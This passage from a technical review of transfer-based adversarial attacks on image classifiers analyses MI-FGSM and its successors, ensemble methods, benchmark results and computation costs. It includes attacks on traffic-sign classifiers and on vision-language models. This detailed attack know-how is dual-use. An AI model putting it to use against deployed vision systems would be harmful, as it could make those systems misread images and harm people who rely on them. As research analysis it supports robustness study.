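| Iterations | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The organisers' report lists the ResNet as ResNet-101, but Dong and colleagues' paper lists it as ResNet-152. The time limit probably shaped these settings. Ten iterations on eight networks take 80 gradient computations per image, the same as 40 iterations on two networks. Twenty iterations on five networks take 100. The untargeted entry took a median of 423 seconds per batch.

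The momentum attack won narrowly, scoring 78.2% against 77.7% for Huang's runner-up. The best of the organisers' baselines, FGSM, scored 34.6%. Huang's attack used no momentum. It averaged the losses of seven networks, computed gradients on randomly distorted copies of the image, and left out undefended networks in later iterations once it had fooled them. Its lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner, so an attacker facing one unknown defence might reasonably have preferred it. Momentum with a large ensemble was competitive with the best methods of 2017, but we can't conclude from this result that momentum was necessary.

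TSAIL had a larger lead in the targeted track, scoring 40.2% against 36.9%, but the result is weak evidence of transfer. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted tests, so it attacked public networks that it expected other entrants to use. Some did, including the second- and fourth-placed defence teams, which built on public adversarially trained networks. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero.

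### Later ensemble methods

Averaging the models' logits with equal weights became a standard test. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) did this with four normally trained networks. It reported an average success rate of 82% against eight defences for its strongest attack, which also transformed the images and smoothed the gradients. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still averaged logits equally across pairs of networks, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) lists the same three options: averaging predictions, logits or losses.

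Other researchers have tried to improve on plain averaging. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposed the common weakness attack (CWA), which looks for images that lie in a flat region of the loss and close to a local optimum of every surrogate. The stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) uses the differences between the models' gradients to correct their average. AdaEA adjusts each model's weight in the ensemble during the attack and reduces conflicts between the models' gradients.

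Tao and colleagues (2025) compared two of these with MI-FGSM, using Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 as surrogates. They halved the usual limit to ε = 8/255 and ran ten iterations. The table gives success rates on three networks outside the ensemble.

| Attack | ResNet-101 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
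| I-FGSM | 12.3% | 26.2% | 13.6% |
| SVRE | 25.1% | 42.1% | 25.9% |
| AdaEA | 29.8% | 44.8% | 29.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 32.2% | 48.0% | 31.7% |
| PGN | 58.2% | 75.2% | 65.2% |
| NCS | 59.9% | 73.0% | 64.0% |
| AdaNCS | 63.2% | 77.7% | 67.5% |

MI-FGSM with plain logit averaging beat both specialised ensemble methods on all three victims. The last three attacks did far better by changing how they compute or scale each gradient rather than how they combine the models. AdaNCS is Tao and colleagues' own method, so independent tests would be useful. NCS was also slower in a separate timing test on one surrogate, taking 288 seconds compared with 21 for MI-FGSM.

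Results from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. The benchmark used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together as surrogates, with MI-FGSM as the default loop. The averages below again exclude the surrogates, so they cover nine test columns.

| Method | Average without the surrogates (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone | 27.7% |
| CWA | 43.2% |
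| SVRE | 51.4% |
| Plain ensemble | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 52.6% |
| More Bayesian Attack | 63.0% |

Using four surrogates instead of one nearly doubled the average success rate. The rate rose from 26.2% to 67.5% on Visformer, a vision transformer, but only from 40.6% to 43.4% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is suboptimal and that adaptive methods, which they say include AdaEA, SVRE and CWA, outperform plain ensembles. Their own results hardly support this. AdaEA beats the plain ensemble by less than half a point, and SVRE and CWA do worse than the plain ensemble. The only large gain came from the More Bayesian Attack, which fine-tunes a surrogate to estimate a probability distribution over its parameters, then attacks many models sampled from that distribution. This method requires extra training to produce better surrogates,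 but still combines them by simple averaging.

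## How other attacks are built on the MI-FGSM loop

At each iteration, the MI-FGSM loop needs a list of numbers as long as the image, and it handles that list in the same way wherever it comes from. Write $q_t$ for the list that the attacker supplies:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{q_t}{\|q_t\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^*_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

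MI-FGSM sets $q_t$ to the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image. Many later attacks keep both formulas and change only $q_t$. They may compute the gradient at a different image, average several gradients, or use another loss or a modified surrogate. The ensemble attacks above also change only $q_t$, using the gradient of a loss that combines several networks. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues could therefore use MI-FGSM as the default loop for attacks that change the input, the loss, the surrogate or the ensemble. The only exceptions were attacks with their own optimisation procedure.

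The perturbation limit holds for every choice of $q_t$, but it applies only to the image that the attack outputs. The attacker never submits the other images used to compute gradients, so these can differ from the original by much more than ε, as they do in several of the attacks below.

Unless stated otherwise, the benchmark averages in this section include success on the surrogate itself. MI-FGSM averages 38.3%.

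### Nesterov's look-ahead

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced Polyak's momentum with Nesterov's. Nesterov's method first moves the point along the accumulated direction and then computes the gradient there. Their attack, NI-FGSM, does the same with the image:

$$x^{nes}_t = x^*_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t, \qquad q_t = \nabla_x J(x^{nes}_t, y)$$

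Lin and colleagues expected the gradient at the look-ahead point to correct the accumulated direction before each image update and help the attack escape poor maxima sooner. The attack still computes one gradient per iteration.

The scale of *g* doesn't affect MI-FGSM, but it sets the length of the look-ahead in NI-FGSM. With μ = 1, the L1 norm of $g_t$ is at most *t*, so in a 299-by-299 colour photograph its average absolute entry is at most *t*/268,203. Before the tenth step, the look-ahead would change pixel values by less than 0.0001 grey levels on average, and NI-FGSM would be almost identical to MI-FGSM. Dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value instead of its L1 norm, as Torchattacks does for MI-FGSM, makes the look-ahead 268,203 times as long, or up to 14.4 grey levels on average. If NI-FGSM transfers noticeably better than MI-FGSM, the code probably uses a larger scale than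 the printed formula.

NI-FGSM's measured advantage over MI-FGSM varies. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) found that NI-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 51.7% of images, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark, the averages are 40.0% for NI-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. In the three-network ensemble test by Tao and colleagues (2025), NI-FGSM did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on all three networks outside the ensemble.

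### Gradients from neighbouring images

Wang and He also proposed variance tuning, which samples images around the current one to find out how typical its gradient is. They define the "gradient variance" at an image *x* as

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

where each $r_i$ is a random change, drawn uniformly for every pixel value from −βε to βε. This is not a variance in the statistical sense. It is a list of signed differences between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at *x*.

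Variance-tuned MI-FGSM, or VMI-FGSM, adds the difference found at the previous image to the current gradient:

$$q_t = \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) + V(x^*_{t-1})$$

Suppose that for one pixel value the gradient at the previous image was 0.6, but the neighbours' average was 0.1, a difference of −0.5. If the current gradient is 0.3, adding this difference makes the entry in $q_t$ −0.2, which pushes the pixel value down instead of up. The correction is based on the assumption that most of the 0.6 was specific to that exact point and that the current gradient contains a similar excess.

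In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues write the formula with the variance at the current image, so the current gradient cancels out and $q_t$ is the neighbours' average gradient. Wang and He's algorithm uses the variance at the previous image, so $q_t$ is the neighbours' average gradient at that image plus the change in the gradient since then. Its first step is the same as in MI-FGSM because there is no previous image.

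Wang and He used 20 neighbours and β = 1.5. At ε = 16, a neighbour's pixel values can therefore differ from the current image's by up to 24 grey levels, and from the original's by up to 40. Each iteration takes 21 gradient computations, or 210 for the whole attack. (An efficient program needs only 190, because the attack never uses the variance from the last iteration.)

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception v4, and from 6.2% to 17.5% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Adding the same correction to NI-FGSM raised its rate on Inception v4 from 51.7% to 76.5%. In the benchmark, VMI-FGSM has an average success rate of 52.7%.

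### Searching for flat maxima

Sampling neighbours can also help the attacker find a flat maximum of the surrogate's loss. One intuition for why flatness might help is that the victim's loss may have a similar shape but be slightly shifted. An image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss could then miss the victim's peak, while an image on a broad plateau would still have a high loss on both networks.

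Penalizing gradient norm (PGN) subtracts a penalty for steepness from the loss:

$$\max_{x^*} \; J(x^*, y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_x J(x_i, y)\|_2$$

where $x_i$ is a random point near the adversarial image. Maximising this directly requires second derivatives, because the penalty already contains a gradient. Its derivative is $Hu$, where *H* is the Hessian and *u* is the gradient at $x_i$ divided by its L2 norm. PGN estimates such terms from the difference between two ordinary gradients. For a small distance *h*,

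$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x_i - hu, y)}{h}$$

If the attacker also takes the gradient of the loss at $x_i$, the whole expression becomes a weighted average:

$$q_t \approx \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}\Big)\nabla_x J(x_i, y) + \frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla_x J(x_i - hu, y)$$

PGN mixes the gradient at a nearby point with the gradient at a point slightly downhill from it, so it needs two gradient computations for each sampled point. It averages 70.6% in the benchmark. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN and presents experimental evidence that flatness helps transfer, but acknowledges that there is not yet a theory linking the two.

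Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, proposed a cheaper method, NCS. It samples *N* points around the image and seeks a high average loss *E* with a low standard deviation σ, by maximising *E* − λσ. Differentiating gives

$$q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \lambda\,\frac{J_i - E}{\sigma}\Big)\nabla_x J(x'_i, y)$$

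where $J_i$ is the loss at the sampled point $x'_i$. Points with below-average loss receive more weight, so the attack works hardest to raise the low spots. But Qiu and colleagues set λ to α/*T*, which is about 0.0006 with their step size of 1.6/255. With 20 points, no loss can be more than about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so no weight can differ from 1 by more than 0.3%. At this setting, the penalty on uneven losses has almost no effect, and $q_t$ is practically a plain average. Any advantage over plain averaging must then come from where the attacker places the points.

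NCS places them in two stages. It first draws each point at random within 2ε of the current image, or 32 grey levels at ε = 16. It then moves each pixel value of that point by 0.15ε, or 2.4 levels, with the aim of reaching a worse spot for the attacker. If even the worse spots have a high loss, the region should be flat. Finding the worst direction would normally take another gradient computation per point, but NCS avoids this by reusing gradients from earlier iterations:

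$$x'_{t,i} = x_{t,i} - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\tilde g_{t-2,i} - \tilde g_{t-1,i}\big)$$

$\tilde g_{t-1,i}$ is the gradient at the *i*-th sampled point of the previous iteration, and γ is the size of the move. A simpler version moves the point against $\tilde g_{t-1,i}$, which would lower the loss if the gradient had not changed. Qiu and colleagues preferred the formula above because it transferred better in their tests. Their formula is harder to interpret as a move toward lower loss, since the latest gradient has the opposite sign from the simpler version. The *i*-th points of different iterations are also separate random draws. NCS may therefore work partly for reasons other than the worst-case search that motivated it.

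Maximin expected flatness (MEF), the method in a later version of the same paper, averages 77.5% in the benchmark, the highest among the attacks that change how the gradient is computed. PGN is second.

### Random and scaled copies of the image

Another group of attacks transforms the image before passing it to the surrogate. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed this idea from data augmentation, which trains networks on altered copies of their training images to reduce overfitting. Their diverse input method (DIM) uses

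$$q_t = \nabla_x J\big(T(x^*_t; p), y\big)$$

With probability *p*, the function *T* resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues set *p* to 0.5. For a 299-pixel image, the new side length is between 299 and 329 pixels, and the padding brings it to 330. The operation is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to the original pixels. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing and padding produced the adversarial examples that transferred best.

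DIM makes a new random choice at each iteration and computes only one gradient, so it takes about as much compute as MI-FGSM. Its benchmark average is 49.6%, more than 11 points higher than MI-FGSM's. Successive gradients differ partly because the transformations differ, so the accumulator also averages over the transformations, much as momentum averages over random batches in training.

Lin and colleagues' scale-invariant method (SIM) averages over fixed copies instead:

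$$q_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J\big(x^*_t / 2^i, y\big)$$

"Scale" refers to the pixel values, not the size of the image. With *m* = 5, the attack uses the original image and four copies with pixel values multiplied by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Lin and colleagues found that the average loss of four networks stayed similar when they multiplied pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 1.3. They reasoned that a network preceded by such a transformation acts as a new model, so the copies provide an ensemble without extra training. They call this "model augmentation".

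SIM helps only because the loss is not perfectly scale-invariant, so copies of the image with similar losses can have different gradients. If the loss were exactly the same function of the image at every scale, its gradient with respect to the original pixel values would be the same too, and SIM would make the same updates as MI-FGSM while computing five times as many gradients. The darkest copy, at 0.0625 of the original brightness, is outside the range that Lin and colleagues tested. SIM averages 47.9% in the benchmark, slightly less than DIM, which needs only a fifth as many gradients.

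Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization (OPS), published in 2025, combines the surrogate with transformation operators and adds random perturbations to the adversarial image. Its average success rate of 91.2% is the highest in the benchmark and almost 15 points above that of L2T, the next-best attack that transforms the input. On ViT, a vision transformer, OPS succeeds on 90.6% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. L2T does better in the benchmark's targeted test, which uses 300 iterations, averaging 56.6% compared with 37.7% for OPS.

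### Other losses and altered surrogates

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the network's final output. Some attacks instead target features, the numbers that a network's middle layers compute, which may respond to textures or parts of objects. Different networks tend to share these features more than they share final decision rules. But some features are specific to one network, so the attacker has to choose which ones to disrupt.

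The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) makes this choice by covering random parts of the image. Call the features at the chosen layer $\varphi_k$. For each of several masked copies, the attacker computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to every feature. Averaging over the copies gives a weight $w_k$, which should be large for features that support the correct label whichever parts of the image are hidden. The attack then lowers the weighted sum of the features:

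$$q_t = -\nabla_x \sum_k w_k\, \varphi_k(x^*_t)$$

If the attacker computes the weights once, before the loop starts, each iteration still needs only one gradient. The masked copies add a fixed amount of computation.

FIA did little better than MI-FGSM in the benchmark. Its published average is 38.6%, although the thirteen rates listed for it average 41.0%. Later attacks that refine the weights did much better. The random patch attack, which masks patches of various sizes, averaged 59.5%. The black-box feature-driven attack, which separates features with positive and negative effects, averaged 71.6%. This suggests that choosing the right features matters more than simply attacking features.

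The attacker can also leave the loss alone and change how the surrogate computes its gradient. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block adds a correction *F*(*z*) to its input *z*. The derivative of the block's output is 1 + *F*′(*z*), where the 1 comes from the connection that skips the correction. The skip gradient method shrinks the second part:

$$\frac{\partial\,(z + F(z))}{\partial z} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 + \gamma\, F'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

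With γ = 0.5, a contribution that passes through three corrections has an eighth of its usual weight, while one that passes only through skip connections keeps its full weight. The method averages 46.5%.

The backward propagation attack (BPA) changes only the backward pass, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its derivative there is also zero, which blocks the gradient. BPA replaces ReLU's derivative with that of SiLU, a smoother function, and makes a similar change to max-pooling layers. It averages 66.5%, well above VMI-FGSM, without computing any extra gradients.

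Retraining the surrogate can help even more. The distribution relevant attack fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match those of the data distribution. It averages 86.4%, second only to OPS in the benchmark's untargeted tests. Fine-tuning adds computation before the attack, but the attacker can reuse the surrogate for many images.

### Momentum's share of the gain

Many of these attacks use the MI-FGSM loop by default, so their published success rates usually include the effect of momentum. Tao and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by running four input transformations with and without momentum. They used a ResNet-34 surrogate, ε = 8/255 and ten iterations, and the table gives the success rates on Inception v3. Admix blends a small part of another image into the input, and the translation-invariant method smooths the gradient to approximate averaging over shifted copies.

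| Input transformation | Without momentum | With momentum | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 36.8% | 16.2 |
| Translation-invariant method | 23.4% | 34.1% | 10.7 |
| DIM | 35.6% | 54.9% | 19.3 |
| SIM | 29.6% | 52.6% | 23.0 |
| Admix | 37.9% | 63.0% | 25.1 |

DIM alone adds 15.0 points to I-FGSM, momentum alone adds 16.2, and the two together add 34.3. About half of the combined improvement therefore comes from the MI-FGSM loop. A reader who saw the combined attack compared only with plain I-FGSM would credit DIM with the whole improvement.

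Momentum helped more when combined with DIM, SIM or Admix than it did alone. Averaging over random transformations may explain some of this for DIM, but not for SIM, whose copies are the same at every iteration. The translation-invariant method is the exception, since with momentum it did slightly worse than MI-FGSM without any transformation.

Xie and colleagues had already run a similar test, with 5,000 images and ε = 15. When transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images, DIM without momentum on 35.5%, MI-FGSM on 36.6%, and DIM with momentum on 63.9%. From ResNet-152 to Inception v3, the corresponding rates were 20.8%, 53.8%, 50.1% and 78.9%. In both cases, input diversity and momentum improved the success rate by similar amounts, and combining them improved it further.

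Some techniques combine less well. In Tao and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, NCS alone reached 62.8%. Adding DIM lowered this to 61.9%, SIM left it unchanged, Admix raised it to 64.2%, and the translation-invariant method lowered it to 47.5%. On ViT-S, a small vision transformer, DIM did raise NCS's rate, from about 35.5% to 38.8%. Much of what input transformations add to MI-FGSM seems to overlap with what NCS already gains from sampling neighbours, although Qiu and colleagues present NCS as easy to combine with other attacks for higher transfer.

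### Visual questions and traffic signs

Researchers have also applied the loop outside ImageNet classification. Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs. The attacks were white-box, and the paper's general settings are ε = 8/255 and ten iterations. The table shows the models' accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. In the second version of the task, the prompt also included text that a separate program had extracted from the image.

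| Model and task | No attack | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | NCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 36.3% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 41.3% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 25.8% |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9% | 49.7% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 31.1% |

All three iterative attacks roughly halved accuracy on the question-only task, but momentum made almost no difference. Similarly, on ImageNet, I-FGSM did about as well as MI-FGSM on the surrogate itself. NCS also gained little from its many extra gradients. The test did not measure whether these images would fool a third model, which is where momentum usually helps.

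Tao and colleagues tested transfer on Chinese traffic signs, again with ResNet-34 as the surrogate. Against VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded on 4.6% of images, MI-FGSM on 23.9% and NCS on 32.7%. Against ResNet-101, the rates were 2.0%, 8.2% and 12.8%. Momentum multiplied I-FGSM's success rate by four or five, but most of the attacks still failed, even against ResNet-101, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate.

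### Counting gradients

Two attacks with the same ε and *T* can have very different running times, because computing gradients takes most of the time and the number computed per iteration varies. The table lists this number for one surrogate, using the original papers' settings, which may differ from the benchmark's.

| Attack | What changes | Gradients per iteration | Benchmark average | Average without the surrogate (arithmetic) |
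|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | – | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | Where the gradient is computed | 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| DIM | Input | 1 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| BPA | Surrogate's backward pass | 1 | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| FIA | Loss | 1, plus masked copies | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| SIM | Input | 5 | 47.9% | 43.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradient | 21 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | Gradient | 20 (for NCS) | 77.5% | 75.7% |
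| PGN | Gradient | 40 (with 20 points) | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| OPS | Input and surrogate | Several | 91.2% | 90.4% |

PGN's count is 40 gradients because it computes two at each sampled point, and Qiu and colleagues used 20 points in their comparisons. This count is consistent with their claim that NCS outperforms the best earlier attack with half the computation.

Computing more gradients per iteration does not always improve transfer. BPA alters the surrogate's backward pass and needs only one gradient per iteration, the same as MI-FGSM. It still transfers better than VMI-FGSM, which samples 20 neighbours and needs 21 gradients. DIM also beats SIM with one gradient instead of five. MEF transfers better than PGN on average, although its earlier version needed only half as many gradients.

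In Tao and colleagues' timing test, I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds and MI-FGSM took 20.9, so momentum added almost no time. NCS took 288.4 seconds, nearly fourteen times as long as MI-FGSM. This ratio is lower than the twentyfold difference in gradient counts, perhaps because part of the running time is fixed. About 7 seconds of fixed time would account for the gap. NCS also used more graphics memory, peaking at 5.4 gigabytes compared with 3.2 for MI-FGSM.

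Some attacks need far more computation. Qiu and colleagues ran reverse adversarial perturbation for 400 iterations, adding ten inner steps to each iteration after the first 100. This takes about 3,400 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and 200 for NCS.

Combining methods also multiplies the computation. Wang and He combined variance tuning with DIM, SIM and the translation-invariant method. If each of the 21 gradients used in variance tuning is an average over five scaled copies, one iteration takes 105 gradient computations. With a single surrogate, the combination averaged a 67.0% success rate against nine defences, 17.5 points more than the baselines. But without variance tuning, the same transformations need only five gradients per iteration, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the variance correction or just from averaging more gradients.

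### Fair comparison

Wang and colleagues complain that many papers compare new attacks with weak baselines, and their results support the complaint. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the benchmark have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. Among attacks that transform the input, the diversity ensemble method is a useful baseline. It resembles DIM but averages gradients over several resized copies, and it scores 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM. Seven of the fifteen methods listed after the diversity ensemble method score lower than it does.

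Wang and colleagues name AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which replace the sign step, as later attacks that fail to beat VMI-FGSM. But AI-FGTM's formula uses one gradient per iteration, as MI-FGSM's does, so comparing it with MI-FGSM would be fairer in terms of computation. AI-FGTM still does worse than MI-FGSM, with an average of 36.3%.

Wang and colleagues also advise against comparing attacks from different classes, because the attacks are not mutually exclusive and their effectiveness varies widely between classes. This is sensible when judging a single idea. However, an attacker who can compute only 200 gradients per image has good reason to compare a better surrogate with a larger sample of neighbours. That comparison would be meaningful if both options used the same number of gradient computations. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses, but their results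 tables give only success rates.

Wang and colleagues also give advice on details that can change the results even when the attack stays the same. They advise using the newer ResNet weights in PyTorch's torchvision library, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and make the networks harder to fool. They also recommend saving the adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG is safer because JPG compression can push the perturbation past its limit.

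The reported success rate of MI-FGSM varies between papers. For examples transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, Dong and colleagues measured 48.8%, Wang and He 43.6%, and Xie and colleagues 36.6%. The first two papers used the same ε, step size and number of iterations but different images. Xie and colleagues used ε = 15 and steps of one grey level. A new attack with a 45% success rate would exceed two of these figures but not the third, so success rates copied from another paper are a poor baseline.

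Published settings can also be inconsistent. Lin and colleagues list 16 iterations with a step size of 1.6 at ε = 16, but their algorithm sets α to ε/*T*, which would be 1. If they used the larger steps, a pixel value could reach its limit after ten iterations, and clipping would affect the remaining six. Anyone reproducing their results would have to guess whether the iteration count or the step size is a misprint.

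## What the sign step and fixed step size cost

Most of the attacks above change how the attacker computes the gradient but keep the last line of the loop, which moves every pixel value by the same amount, α. That line discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, and its fixed step size means the attack cannot take smaller steps near a maximum. Several papers try to fix one or both problems, usually with small gains over MI-FGSM.

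### The angle between the gradient and the step

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, illustrate the lost information with two pixel values whose gradient is (0.5, 0.1). With α = 1, the sign step is (1, 1), although the first pixel value affects the loss five times as strongly as the second. For *N* pixel values with no zero gradient entries, the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector satisfies

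$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{N}\,\|g\|_2} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{0.26}} \approx 0.83$$

which gives an angle of 33.7°. The cosine is 1 only if every entry has the same absolute value. On Inception v3, Cheng and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.63 for I-FGSM, an angle of about 51°. Independent, normally distributed entries would give about 0.80, so real gradients are more uneven than that.

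Under the linear approximation, the sign step is still the best single step when no pixel value may move by more than α. Cheng and colleagues instead compare steps of equal L2 norm. A step along the gradient with the same norm as the sign step (1, 1) is about (1.39, 0.28), and its predicted gain is 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the sign step. It moves the first pixel value by more than α, but the attacker only needs to keep each pixel value's total change within ε, which clipping can ensure.

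The scaled gradient's advantage may not last. Suppose the gradient never changes, ε is 10 and the attack takes ten steps. After eight steps, the scaled gradient has raised the loss by 5.2 and the sign step by 4.8. By then the scaled gradient has pushed the first pixel value to its limit, and the second rises by only 0.28 per step. After ten steps, the sign step has raised the loss by 6.0 and the scaled gradient by 5.3, because the sign step has reached the corner of the permitted box, where a linear loss is highest. The case for keeping the relative sizes of the gradient's components therefore depends on the loss being nonlinear, or on benefits for transfer that this calculation doesn't include.

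### Dropping the sign

Cheng and colleagues propose two replacements for the sign. The fixed-scale version scales the gradient so that its L2 norm matches the sign step's, as in the example. The adaptive-scale version ranks the gradient's entries by absolute value and chooses the multiplier so that the *K*th smallest would move its pixel value by α. With *K* at 120,000, the setting for normally trained victim models, about 55% of the values in a 299-by-299 photograph would move further than α before clipping.

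The table shows results with Inception v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten iterations. Transfer is the average success rate on Inception v4, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet v2 and DenseNet-161. The last column gives the share of pixel values, across all images, whose change exceeded ε before clipping at the tenth iteration.

| Attack | Transfer | L2 norm of the noise | Values past ε |
|---|---|---|---|
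| I-FGSM | 22.5% | 20.2 | 0% |
| Fixed scale, no momentum | 32.9% | 18.5 | 0.8% |
| Adaptive scale, no momentum | 40.5% | 34.9 | 1.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.4% | 46.1 | 0% |
| Fixed scale, momentum | 49.6% | 35.9 | 15% |
| Adaptive scale, momentum | 53.5% | 49.5 | 7.6% |

(The zeros follow from the rule α = ε/*T*.)

Without momentum, the fixed-scale version transfers about 10 points better than I-FGSM with slightly less noise, so a larger perturbation cannot explain the gain. The evidence for the adaptive-scale version is weaker. Its noise is much larger than I-FGSM's, although the reported norms come from runs with *K* at 12,000 and would be smaller at 120,000. Cheng and colleagues also chose *K* by trying values on the same victim models, which an attacker without access to them could not do.

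With momentum, the fixed-scale version only matches MI-FGSM's transfer, though with 22% less noise. Cheng and colleagues say it transfers no better because of clipping, which shortens the step and changes its direction. They attribute the extra clipping to the large size of accumulated gradients, but the fixed-scale version rescales every step to the same norm, so size can't be the cause there. A more likely cause is that the large entries of an accumulated gradient stay large and keep their signs, so the same pixel values take long steps in the same direction until they hit the limit. Against three adversarially trained networks, the fixed-scale version does somewhat better than MI-FGSM, averaging 25.2% over four surrogates compared with 21.8% (calculated).

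In targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, momentum raised the success rate with the sign step but lowered it when an adaptive scale replaced the sign step. These attacks used five surrogates, input diversity and translation-invariant smoothing. On one held-out version of Inception v3, momentum raised the rate from 3.6% to 9.2% with the sign step and lowered it from 22.1% to 12.7% with the adaptive scale. The other two held-out networks showed the same reversal.

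Other attacks keep only part of the magnitude information. The staircase sign method groups the gradient's entries by size and gives each group its own step length. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it scores 31.4% on average, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM. SMI-FGRM bases each step on the logarithm of the entry's size, so very large entries cannot dominate. It scores 53.9% on average, but it also averages gradients from several sampled points, so rescaling alone may not account for its lead over MI-FGSM.

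### A maximum that sign steps cannot reach

An optimisation method converges if it approaches the best permitted value as the number of iterations grows. Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that sign steps may fail to converge even for a concave loss, which has no local maxima below the global maximum. They cite counterexamples for minimising convex functions from *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and Other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019). Maximising a concave function is the same problem with the sign reversed.

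A loss with two pixel values is enough to show the difficulty:

$$J(x_1, x_2) = -|x_1 - x_2| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x_1 + x_2|$$

The loss has its maximum of 0 at (0, 0). Suppose the attack starts at (1.5, 0.5), where the loss is −2, with ε = 2, *T* = 10 and α = 0.2. The gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so I-FGSM lowers the first value by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, which keeps their sum at 2. Once the second value is larger, the gradient becomes (0.5, −1.5) and the step reverses, which also keeps the sum at 2.

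I-FGSM therefore moves to (1.3, 0.7), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), then alternates between the last two points, where the loss is −1.2. Smaller steps could bring it closer to (1, 1), where the loss is −1, but never to the maximum at (0, 0). The two gradients average (−0.5, −0.5), which points toward that maximum. Ordinary gradient steps would follow this direction, but taking the sign removes it.

MI-FGSM behaves differently on this example. With μ = 1, the accumulated gradient eventually becomes negative for both pixel values, and after ten steps the attack reaches (−0.3, −0.1), where the loss is −0.4. If it continues with the same step size, it overshoots. After sixteen steps it is at (−0.1, −1.3), where the loss is −1.9, almost as low as at the start. The second entry of the accumulated gradient is still negative five iterations after the gradient for that pixel value turned positive. A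 counterexample to plain sign steps therefore need not be one to MI-FGSM, but momentum doesn't guarantee convergence either.

The fixed step size causes a separate problem because a method whose steps never shrink can keep crossing a maximum without settling on it, even for a function as simple as −|*x*|. Standard convergence proofs often use steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*. Long, Tao and colleagues report in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* that some proofs also need the momentum parameter to fall towards 0 and others need it to rise towards 1, while attackers generally keep it constant.

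### Choosing *T* in advance

The rule α = ε/*T* also means that the attacker must fix the number of iterations before starting. If an attacker at ε = 16 has run ten steps of 1.6 and wants to know whether twenty would work better, they must start again with steps of 0.8. Stopping the ten-step run after five iterations is not equivalent to running a five-step attack, because no pixel value can have changed by more than 8 at that point.

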